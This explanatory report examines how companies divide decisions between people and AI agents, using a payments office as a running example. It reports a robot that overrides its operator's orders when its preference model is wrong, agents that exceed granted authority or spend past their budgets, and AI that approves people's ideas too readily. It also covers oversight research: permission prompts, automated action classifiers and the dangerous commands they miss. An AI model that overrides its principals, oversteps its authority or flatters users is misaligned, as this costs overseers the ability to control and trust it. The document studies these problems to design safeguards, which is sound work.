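"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot can do at least as well in expectation as one that always obeys if it uses all of a person's orders so far to estimate the weights she gives to different features of an outcome, and acts on the average estimate. The two do equally well only if she never makes a mistake. The learning robot sees each order before it acts and departs from it only when the evidence favours another action, while a robot that always obeys can never do better than her orders. As the learning robot learns, it disobeys more, until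 it follows her only when she has ordered the best action. It can eventually do more for someone who makes many mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less informative.

The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what she might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some features out of the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often, and the person could be worse off than with one that always obeyed. For example, the manager might delay payments at the end of the month to keep enough cash for wages. An agent whose model leaves out cash will treat her sensible orders as mistakes and pay early. Adding irrelevant features had a milder effect. The robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but still learned to do better than the person's orders. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include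 too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also devised a check for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period (ten orders in their simulation). For each order, it looks for weights that would make that order the best choice. If its list of features is complete, it will nearly always find some. If it often fails, the list is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. In an office, the check might still miss the problem with wages if all ten orders came early in the month, when the manager didn't need to save cash.

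Their advice was to aim in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and meanwhile to "err on the side of obedience". OpenAI's rule against treating a predicted decision as a real one is stricter, and it seems right for now. When an agent ignores an order, its manager cannot easily tell whether it understood her aims better than she expressed them, misunderstood them, or pursued some other objective. If there is time, the agent can point out the £900 and wait, which gives her most of the benefit and leaves the decision to her.

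### Criteria for handing over a decision

Managers seldom know the quantities in these models, so they have to judge by the kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven task characteristics that bear on delegation. Five are especially relevant to who should have the final say, and most of those correspond to something in the override calculation.

Criticality is how serious the consequences of failure would be, so it raises *C*, the cost of a missed error. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, which also affects *C*. Uncertainty covers ambiguous inputs and doubt about whether the task will succeed, and it tends to raise the machine's error rate, *p*. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. When checking is easy, a reviewer catches more errors and makes fewer wrong overrides, though software may then be able to do the checking instead. Duration matters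 because conditions can change during a task that takes weeks, after a person has approved the plan.

These criteria can conflict. A task may be so critical that a company wants a person to decide, yet so hard to verify that she can only guess. Giving her the final say would then add little. Tomašev and colleagues propose delegating a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely, and otherwise splitting it until each part passes that test. For example, "Confirm that this bank account belongs to the registered company" is much easier to check than "Decide whether this supplier is sound." Splitting may leave part of the original question unanswered, such as whether the company wants to depend on this supplier at all, and a person should probably decide that.

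The time available for the decision also matters. A person who cannot understand the situation and respond before the harm occurs cannot exercise the final say, however high the stakes. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes Goalkeeper, a naval gun system that can fire at incoming missiles by itself. Crews use that mode only in open water against fast missiles, where the target is unmistakable and falling debris does less harm. People still decide, in advance, when and where to allow automatic firing.

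Tomašev and colleagues derived their criteria largely from research on human organisations and did not test them on working teams. The criteria are enough to decide easy cases, such as a £60 stationery bill or a £40,000 transfer to a new account, but for cases in between the company still has to estimate costs and error rates itself.

### Fixed and changing allocation

A company can decide in advance who has the final say, or let that change as the work proceeds. Under a fixed allocation, the agent might always pay domestic invoices below £500 while the manager decides the rest. Everyone can learn such a rule, and an auditor can check whether people followed it. The model by Athey and colleagues allows such rules, because the company can make the final say depend on anything everyone observes, such as the invoice amount.

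A fixed rule works badly when conditions change in ways it doesn't cover. If criminals start sending forged invoices for £450, the agent will still pay them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using fixed checks in stable conditions and reassigning work as needed during long or uncertain tasks. In their scheme, whoever delegated the task watches for triggers such as a failed check, an overspent budget, a new instruction or a security warning. The response depends mainly on reversibility. Software can automatically reassign a failed task whose effects it can undo, but if the task is critical and irreversible, the system should stop or call a person.

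Tomašev and colleagues warn that a task can bounce between agents that are all barely qualified for it, and suggest waiting periods before anyone reassigns it. They would also let agents with good records act with less supervision, but an agent can build a good record by taking only easy work. Correctly paying 5,000 small bills is little evidence that a payments agent can detect a forged £40,000 invoice. Before a company widens an agent's authority, it should look at the agent's record on the kind of decision it is about to hand over.

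The person also needs warning before the machine hands a decision back to her. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to do anything useful, but she may get the blame. An agent that passes a disputed payment to the manager two minutes before the bank closes puts the manager in a similar position.

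### Reserving moral decisions for people

Some people would object to letting a machine make certain decisions even if it made fewer errors than a person would. Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, apply this view to military teams. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including privacy, safety and freedom as well as life. Under what they call meaningful human control, people make all the moral decisions and have enough time and information to do so. A machine may still carry out a moral decision once a person has made it.

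Team design patterns are reusable plans for dividing work between people and machines. In one pattern, the machine does the routine work while a person watches and takes over if a moral question comes up. For example, a drone might survey an area by itself at low altitude. If civilians appear, a person decides whether to keep the drone low, for a thorough search, or send it higher to protect their privacy.

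In a second pattern, the person makes that decision before take-off by forbidding the drone to fly low over civilians. She has more time to think than she would during the flight, but less information, because she does not know who will be there or why the search might matter. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore favour making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand while leaving room for last-minute changes. In another variant, the machine detects that a moral question has arisen and leaves the answer to a person. She need not watch all the time, but she depends on the machine to detect when her judgement is needed.

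The distinction between making a moral decision and carrying one out is not always clear. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare a guided torpedo that hits a target chosen by a person, a mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, and a vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Each has more freedom than the last to interpret its order, and they leave experts to judge when the machine has begun to decide for itself. Their definition of a moral decision is also very broad. It could include delaying an invoice for a week, since that could affect a small supplier's livelihood, but few companies would want a person to consider every delay for that reason.

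The researchers also asked eight soldiers to try a virtual-reality search-and-rescue mission with dog-shaped robots after an explosion in a block of flats. Some participants thought human control was important but did not want to achieve it by approving many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. This suggests that soldiers would resist a design that requires their approval at every step, and the researchers responded by adding a requirement to limit communication. The exercise was small, and the researchers had not yet committed the teams to particular patterns, so it does not show which pattern works best.

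### Limits on delegated authority

A company that lets an agent act without approval can still limit what it may do. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways in which an agent can exceed its authority: it can use a permission that nobody granted, spend more than its budget, or go on acting after its time is up. A limit on scope, a spending cap and an expiry time address these in turn. For example, a payments manager might authorise the agent to pay approved domestic suppliers, up to £5,000 in total, until Friday evening.

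Payment systems were designed for a person who is present at checkout and offer little support for authority delegated to software, as Kaushik, chief technology officer of the sign-in standards body FIDO Alliance, points out. The Agent Payments Protocol tries to fill this gap with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. One mandate covers the purchase and a linked one covers the payment, and both can serve as evidence in a dispute. If the user will not be present, she can sign a mandate in advance that limits the budget, the payees, the size of each payment and the dates, according to a summary by the payments firm Eco. The protocol's specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish. Card companies are also working on this problem. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a plan by EMVCo,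 a card standards body, to let those involved in a card payment see what the customer authorised an agent to do.

Limits are harder to maintain when agents delegate to other agents. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that an agent may never pass on more than it has. The permissions and scope it hands over must fall within its own, the budget must fit within what it has left, and the end date can be no later than its own. Checking each transfer separately is not enough, because if a payments agent has £5,000 and gives two helpers £3,000 each, neither transfer exceeds its budget, but together the helpers can spend £6,000. The budgets of all the helpers must therefore add up to no more than what the agent has left.

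A team of agents can exceed its spending limit when a message is lost, even if its arithmetic is correct. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe an agent with permission to make two payments, split between helpers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends one too, but the confirmation is lost. The software in charge waits, concludes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B spends it, and then A's original payment goes through. The team has now made three payments with permission for two, although every step looked reasonable. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the allowance blocked until there is proof that the payment did or did not happen. This protects the limit, but some of the money may remain unusable for a long time.

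Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that may read confidential files and send external email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, adds a list of forbidden combinations to each grant of authority. When an agent delegates, its helper gets only the permissions that both the agent's grant and the helper's own role allow, and must follow every prohibition that applies to either. Delegation therefore never adds permissions or removes prohibitions. In the payments office, the company could forbid any agent to change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier in the same session. Muruaga argues that software outside the AI model has to enforce such rules, because a model can ignore a written instruction to ask first.

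Someone must also approve requests that go beyond the limits. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, these requests always go to the human at the top of the chain, and an agent cannot approve a request from its own helper. This prevents agents from widening one another's authority, but a long chain could send that person more requests than they can read. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for new authority.

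A person may want to withdraw authority she has already given an agent. The withdrawal may not reach a disconnected agent at once, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived grants and live checks for high-risk powers. Ferreira (2026) explains in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that withdrawing an agent's authority is different from switching it off. A customer may be able to cancel the authority it gave an agent, while only the vendor can shut the agent down. A company should find out before an emergency who holds each power.

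Developers have not settled on one design for this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that a few early proposals agree on narrowing authority at each step, but nobody has yet found a way to describe a task precisely enough for software and clearly enough for users. A manager understands "Pay our usual suppliers," but a program needs something more exact, such as a list of 300 account numbers, which the manager would find hard to follow.

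An agent can stay within a precise limit and still make a bad decision. As Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." The payments agent confused two suppliers with similar names, and both may have been on the approved list. A £50,000 budget, a Friday expiry date and a ban on passing the work to other agents would not have stopped the £40,000 transfer. A £500 limit on each payment would have stopped it, but would also have sent every invoice over £500 back to the manager.

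## How should a team be put together from what its members do well?

Limits on an agent's authority do not settle which work it should do in the first place. Engineers call that choice function allocation, and their best-known early method was a list. In 1951 Paul Fitts and colleagues, on a committee of the US National Research Council, compared what people and machines do well, as preparation for a national air traffic control system. The table below shortens the version that Cummings (2014) reproduces in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*

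| | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow |
| Consistency | Ideal for repetitive work | Unreliable, and they tire |
| Attention | Many channels at once | Mostly one channel |
| Memory | Exact reproduction | Principles and strategies |
| Reasoning | Deductive, fast, poor at correcting errors | Inductive, slow, good at correcting errors |
| Perception | Cope badly with variation and noise | Cope better |

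A payments office that followed the list would use software to compare 400 invoices with 400 orders, and ask a clerk to judge whether a smudged scan is genuine.

Parts of the list are out of date. For example, it favours people in perception, but software has since beaten them at classifying photographs. Updating the list would easily fix such errors, but it would not answer an objection that Sidney Dekker and David Woods raised in 2002. They argued that handing a task to a machine changes the work that remains and creates new work, whereas the list treats tasks as separate pieces that can be handed over without affecting the rest.

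A clerk who matches invoices by hand also learns how each supplier usually bills, and may notice when an invoice looks odd. Once an agent does the matching, she maintains the supplier list, interprets the agent's notes, and decides what to do about exceptions involving suppliers whose invoices she no longer reads. She may be worse at this new job, so her accuracy at matching is a poor guide to how well the new team will do.

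Designers still think much as Fitts did. Begum and Aqlan (2025), in *Function Allocation in Human-Machine Teaming*, examined 17 studies closely and found repeated advice that people and machines should make up for each other's weaknesses. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, adds people's preferences as a criterion. It recommends that AI do what it does best or what people would rather not do, such as dull or dangerous work. Ability and preference can conflict, as when a clerk judges expense receipts better than the AI does but hates reading them.

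### Skill, rule, knowledge and expertise

Cummings allocates work by the kind of thinking it requires. In 1983 the engineer Jens Rasmussen divided behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge, and Cummings adds expertise. Uncertainty generally rises from skills to expertise. The aviation examples and the allocation below are hers.

| Behaviour | In a cockpit | In the payments office | Who should do it |
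|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: practised, nearly automatic correction of errors | Holding height and heading | Copying figures into the ledger | The machine, if its sensors are reliable |
| Rule: choosing a procedure and following it | Looking up the steps for an engine warning | Matching an invoice to an order | Possibly the machine, if the rules are well tested |
| Knowledge: planning from an understanding of the situation | Choosing to land on the Hudson River after the engines failed | Working out why a supplier billed twice | The person, while a machine sorts and filters the information |
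| Expertise: judgement formed in many different situations | Coping with a failure unlike any before | Suspecting a plausible invoice | The person, with help from a machine |

Autopilots fly steadily for longer than people can, because people struggle to keep their full attention on anything for more than 20 to 30 minutes and take about half a second to react. But even when a machine does a task better, giving it that task changes the rest of the team's work. Driverless mining trucks, for example, follow the same line so exactly that they wear ruts in the road unless engineers program in some variation, and the ruts hamper vehicles with human drivers.

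Recognising which rule applies is often the hard part of rule-based work. A route planner finds the quickest road but may not have data on this morning's accident. Uncertainty can also move a task up the scale. Matching invoices is rule-based work until two suppliers have nearly the same name, and then someone has to find out who they are.

A single event can need several kinds of behaviour at once. When an airliner landed on the Hudson River in 2009, the captain chose the river, while the flight-control system trimmed the aircraft and computed the best gliding speed, which is difficult for a pilot to maintain by hand. Cummings thinks this mutual support was critical to the outcome.

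In 2014 she wrote that knowledge-based reasoning and expertise were beyond computers "for now". Current models plan and reason about situations nobody wrote a rule for, so a company can no longer assume that the bottom two rows belong to people. Her questions about uncertainty are still useful, and a company should still ask whether the machine receives all the information it needs and whether anyone has tested it on cases as unusual as the one at hand.

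### Sending each case to the member likelier to be right

Both methods allocate whole types of task, but cases of the same type can differ a great deal. Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that allocates them one at a time. The designers collect past cases for which they know the right answer, along with what the machine and the person each said. From these they train a model to estimate, for a new case *x*, the chance *m*(*x*) that the machine will be right and the chance *h*(*x*) that the person will be. The case goes to the person if

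*h*(*x*) − *m*(*x*) > *k*,

where *k* is zero if only accuracy matters and higher if her time is expensive. A cruder rule looks only at the machine's confidence and passes on everything below a threshold. That can waste her time on cases that baffle her as well.

Suppose 100 invoices arrive, 70 routine and 30 unusual. The machine gets 95% of the routine ones and 60% of the unusual ones right. The person gets 80% of the routine ones and 85% of the unusual ones right.

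| Arrangement | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 66.5 | 18 | 84.5 |
| Person alone | 56 | 25.5 | 81.5 |
| Perfect routing | 66.5 | 25.5 | 92 |
| Routing that is correct 80% of the time | 64.4 | 24 | 88.4 |
| Random routing | 61.25 | 21.75 | 83 |

The person is less accurate than the machine overall, but with perfect routing she adds 7.5 correct answers. With random routing, she makes the team worse than the machine alone. If a share *r* of each kind of case is routed correctly, the team gets 74 + 18*r* right, so *r* has to exceed about 58% before she helps.

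Sending a routine case to the person by mistake lowers the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points on average, while leaving an unusual case with the machine lowers it by 25. When it is unclear whether a case is routine, the router should therefore send it to the person, as long as she has time.

The company could instead have both of them judge every invoice and investigate when they disagree. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would be right on 97.5 invoices in 100. But the person would then have to check all 100, somebody would have to settle the disagreements correctly, and a good forgery might well fool both.

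### Why people delegate badly

Either a person or a machine can decide which team member handles each task. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared people and an AI in this role, using 100 photographs that each had to be sorted into one of ten categories. The AI was an image classifier from Google, and the people were online workers who earned five cents for each correct answer. Some worked alone. Others could hand any picture to the AI after seeing it, knowing how accurate the AI was in general but not how it would classify that picture. In a third arrangement, the AI passed a picture to a person whenever its confidence was below the people's average accuracy.

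| Arrangement | Pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Ceiling, if one of the two being right were always enough | 89.9% |

The AI gained ten points by delegating to people who performed worse than it did. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone. When people delegated instead, they gained so little that the difference could be due to chance.

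Dislike of the AI did not explain this. On the easier pictures, people sensibly delegated more as the difficulty rose, but on the hard ones their choices were unrelated to difficulty. In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues explained a good strategy to one group (delegate unless you are certain) and imposed it on another. Both groups delegated much more, but the imposed strategy raised accuracy by only 2.7 points and the explained one by 1.9, which again could be chance. Neither group did measurably better than the AI alone.

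Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge, the ability to judge what they know. Their subjects had some, but too little to sort the hard cases well. Among the pictures they kept for themselves, subjects were right on 87% when they reported the highest certainty and on 43% when they reported the lowest.

The AI's advantage depended on a realistic estimate of its own accuracy. Its average confidence was 76.9%, and it got 77 of the 100 pictures right. An overconfident agent would be much worse at choosing which cases to hand over. The payments agent reported a clean match for the wrong supplier, so a confidence threshold would probably have left the £40,000 invoice with it.

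The 87% also comes from a calculation. People in that group classified all 100 pictures, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the AI would have used. Someone who received only hard cases all day might tire or lose heart.

### How often teams beat their best member

Complementarity means that a team does better than its best member alone. Many studies apply only an easier test, which is whether the team does better than the person alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

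The comparison across tasks uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks of creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |
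| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine, which fits what Fügener and colleagues found about metaknowledge.

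In more than 95% of the arrangements, the AI gave its view and a person then made the final decision. The average loss is therefore evidence about people who review a machine's answers. It is much weaker evidence about teams that divide the work, because only three of the experiments fixed a division in advance. Those three averaged a gain of 0.22, which could be due to chance. The review also excluded any task that one member could not attempt alone, and teams may help most with such tasks.

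Nearly all of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams still did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than their better member working alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

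Teams that divided the work did better on both measures. This supports the routing idea only weakly, because experiments that divide the work may also differ from the rest in other ways. The results varied widely, and nearly all of that variation reflected real differences between the experiments. The average therefore gives a company a reason to test its own team against the AI working alone, but the company can't use it to predict the result.

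### Field experiments with generative AI

Most research on these teams has taken place in laboratories. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* about the 76 studies O'Neill and colleagues reviewed. Two large experiments from 2024 came closer to ordinary work, but they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now far behind the best models.

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) had 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spend a day on real product problems from their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research employee, with or without AI. Expert judges rated the quality of each proposal without knowing which arrangement had produced it. Compared with a person working alone without AI, a pair without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher and a person with AI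 0.37 higher. Researchers working without AI leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but AI led both groups to propose much the same mix.

The AI helped less with choosing among ideas. Everyone produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs using AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. The AI users still had better proposals because their ideas were better to begin with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to approve of what people propose, where a colleague would object. A company might therefore use AI to generate ideas and ask people to choose among them without it, but the experiment did not test that combination.

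Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent to make advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could chat, write text and choose or generate pictures, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per person than people with a human partner, but a human pair still produced about a third more in total than one person with an agent.

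Independent raters preferred the text in advertisements made by human-AI teams and the pictures in those made by human pairs. The human-AI teams' advertisements were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, and found no overall difference between the two groups in clicks, cost or reading time.

Participants let the AI write 58% of the text, whereas the average share in human pairs was necessarily half. Those who delegated more got better text but no better pictures, so delegation seemed to help only where the AI was strong. But participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated more may have differed in other ways.

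Neither experiment included an AI working alone, so neither can show that people and AI do better together than either does alone. This matters especially for the Procter & Gamble experiment, because many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals.

### How many people and how many machines

The Procter & Gamble results also bear on team size. Adding a second person when one person already had AI raised average quality only from 0.37 to 0.39. But about 15% of the pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI and 6% of individuals without it. The difference between the first two groups narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. If the difference is real, a second person is more useful to a company looking for one outstanding product than to a company that needs fifty adequate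 reports.

In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) compared four kinds of team in simulated emergencies: all people, two people and one AI, one person and two AIs, and all AIs. The mixed teams outscored the all-human ones, but the AI-only teams did best. These results come from one simulation, and a real emergency would include events that the simulation's designers had not thought of.

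McNeese and colleagues also asked participants how much their team seemed to share an understanding of the task. The answers did not predict performance, so a company should not judge its mix of people and machines by whether staff feel the team works well together.

The mix can also affect how the remaining people behave. A National Academies presentation on trust describes a 2022 study by Schelble and colleagues in which people trusted an AI teammate less after becoming the only human on the team. The presentation also reports that lower trust in an AI teammate is associated with worse team performance. If a firm replaces its clerks one at a time, the last clerk might therefore work less well with the agent than the earlier groups did, a problem that a trial with a full office would not reveal.

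### Measuring competence when the model changes

The figures in the routing example are for one model, which the company may replace within months. Suppose the new model gets 98% of routine invoices and 80% of unusual ones right. Alone, it gets 92.6% of all invoices right. If the company keeps its old router, which is correct 80% of the time, the team gets 91.3% right. Including the person, which used to add nearly four correct answers per hundred, now reduces the total by more than one. The router would have to be correct about 89% of the time to justify keeping her in the process on accuracy alone.

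Remeasuring the machine's accuracy takes a long time. A trial of 100 invoices contains only 30 unusual ones. If the machine gets 18 of those right, its true accuracy on unusual invoices could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. To estimate it to within five percentage points either way, the company would need about 370 unusual invoices. It would have to wait for more than 1,200 invoices in all to get that many, and the supplier may release another model in the meantime.

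The company can shorten the wait by keeping a set of old cases with verified answers, weighted towards unusual ones, and testing each new model on them before it handles live payments. It should add recent frauds regularly, or the test will only measure how well the model catches older kinds of fraud. It should also check whether the new model's confidence still matches its accuracy, because a threshold that suited the old model may send the person far too many cases or hardly any.

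Records of old cases don't measure how well the person is doing now. If the router sends her only unusual invoices, the company stops learning how she would handle routine ones. The company can send a small random sample of invoices to both her and the machine, whatever the router recommends, and check the answers independently.

A person's impressions of a machine are not a reliable guide to how often it makes mistakes. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* argues that people find a better AI's errors harder to recognise, because the things a language model makes up go from obvious to plausible as it improves. Someone who works with an improving model may see fewer mistakes partly because it makes fewer and partly because she misses more of them.

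### What happens to human skill

The person's accuracy can change too. In the original example, suppose the specialist seldom handles invoices from start to finish for a few years and, as a result, her accuracy on unusual ones falls from 85% to 70%. With routing that is correct 80% of the time, the team's score falls from 88.4 to 84.8, barely above the machine's 84.5. The company would be paying for a specialist who adds almost nothing to the team's score, and it would have no good substitute if the machine failed.

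However, she would not necessarily lose skill. Cummings argues that expertise comes from using knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many system failures is more of an expert than one who has flown the same number of hours without any. By that reasoning, a router that sends an experienced clerk only strange invoices might improve her judgement, provided she later finds out whether she was right.

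The danger is greater for beginners. In Cummings's scheme, a person needs knowledge before she can acquire expertise, and a trainee clerk gains much of that knowledge from ordinary invoices. If the machine processes all of them, the company may keep its current experts for years and then find that nobody can replace them. Cummings uses the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 to show what can happen when people meet an unusual case unprepared. Ice caused the aircraft's sensors to give false readings, and in her account the pilots had not gained the knowledge or expertise to cope.

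There is little direct evidence about how quickly AI erodes skill. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their averages do not show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. One worrying result comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), which studied Polish clinics where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found growths that can become cancer 28% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same months. The AI assisted with whole examinations, whereas a router would leave the doctor to handle some cases alone.

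A company can give people some routine work as practice. In the routing example, with perfect routing, moving ten of the 70 routine invoices from the machine to the person would lose 1.5 correct answers. The practice makes up for that loss if it keeps her accuracy on the 30 unusual invoices at least five percentage points higher than it would be without practice. For a trainee, the benefit comes later, on unusual cases she cannot yet handle, so a manager who looks only at this month's accuracy will probably give the invoices to the machine.

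## What goes wrong when a person supervises a machine?

A machine that does a job well leaves its supervisor with little to do except wait for it to fail. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plants, explained why people do this badly. Bainbridge observed that engineers who distrust human operators automate everything they can and leave the operators the rest. The operators usually have to watch the automation and take over when it cannot handle a situation, which can be harder than their previous work.

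The person's attention lapses first, within about half an hour if very little happens on the display, however motivated they are. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off from Detroit without setting the wing flaps correctly. The warning system they relied on also failed, and the crash killed all but one of the people on board, as Kaber and Endsley recount in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997). Some plants make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

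A supervisor whose attention has drifted also loses track of the situation. Someone who controls a plant by hand has had time to work out what it is about to do and how she will respond. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must take over suddenly has no time to do this. The machine may also have hidden part of the problem by correcting for it. In 1985 an engine lost power on a China Airlines Boeing 747 over the Pacific. The crew were trying to restart it and did not notice how much the autopilot was correcting to keep the wings level. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell thousands of feet before he regained control. US investigators blamed his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments.

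A supervisor usually needs more skill to take over than to run the machine normally, because something has gone wrong, yet she is out of practice. She may overshoot when she adjusts a valve, and then be unable to tell whether the strange readings come from the fault or her own correction. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had to go from watching to acting within seconds.

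Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this account in a 1995 experiment. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, and the researchers varied how much control people kept. People who kept more control lost less awareness of the situation, and when the system failed, those who were less aware took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they were receiving answers instead of working them out. If they are right, telling supervisors to concentrate harder will not help much, because a person can read every recommendation attentively without doing the thinking she would need to take over.

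To find a better division of work, Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways of sharing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students played a simple game in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. The students eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped carry out their choices but left the strategy to them. They eliminated fewer when it also proposed strategies. The most boxes reached the centre when the students had no automation. The game was short and far simpler than running a refinery, but the result supports automating the execution of a task before the planning.

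### Checking a machine's work

The payments manager approves recommendations and never has to take over the controls, but she may still have these problems even if she looks at every invoice. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), an experiment by Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch, 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

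The people who followed the robot inspected almost the whole surface of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high, much as the other group did. Cymek and colleagues concluded that those who followed the robot had probably looked less attentively. A company would not discover this by logging how long its inspectors spend on each board or asking them whether they were careful.

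Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of it among professional software testers. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user's permission before it runs a command. A research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it would measure. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. If a payments reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, instead of the 60% assumed earlier, they would remove about five of the agent's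 40 errors.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The program blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. In this test, adding the human check to the automatic one would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

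Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not protecting their own code. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the program blocks, which a company would need to know to judge how much the protection would disrupt its work. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that repeatedly asking people to confirm actions does not keep them safe, but he pointed out that the program still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation.

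Anthropic also found a difference in ordinary use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

Checking properly takes extra work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, she cannot check its reasoning as it works. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and a payment to the wrong supplier can pass that test if the name is nearly right.

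### How people supervise agents in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are probably for safe commands. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But Anthropic reports that when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they show that people are willing to refuse an agent when a decision is large enough for them to have an opinion about it.

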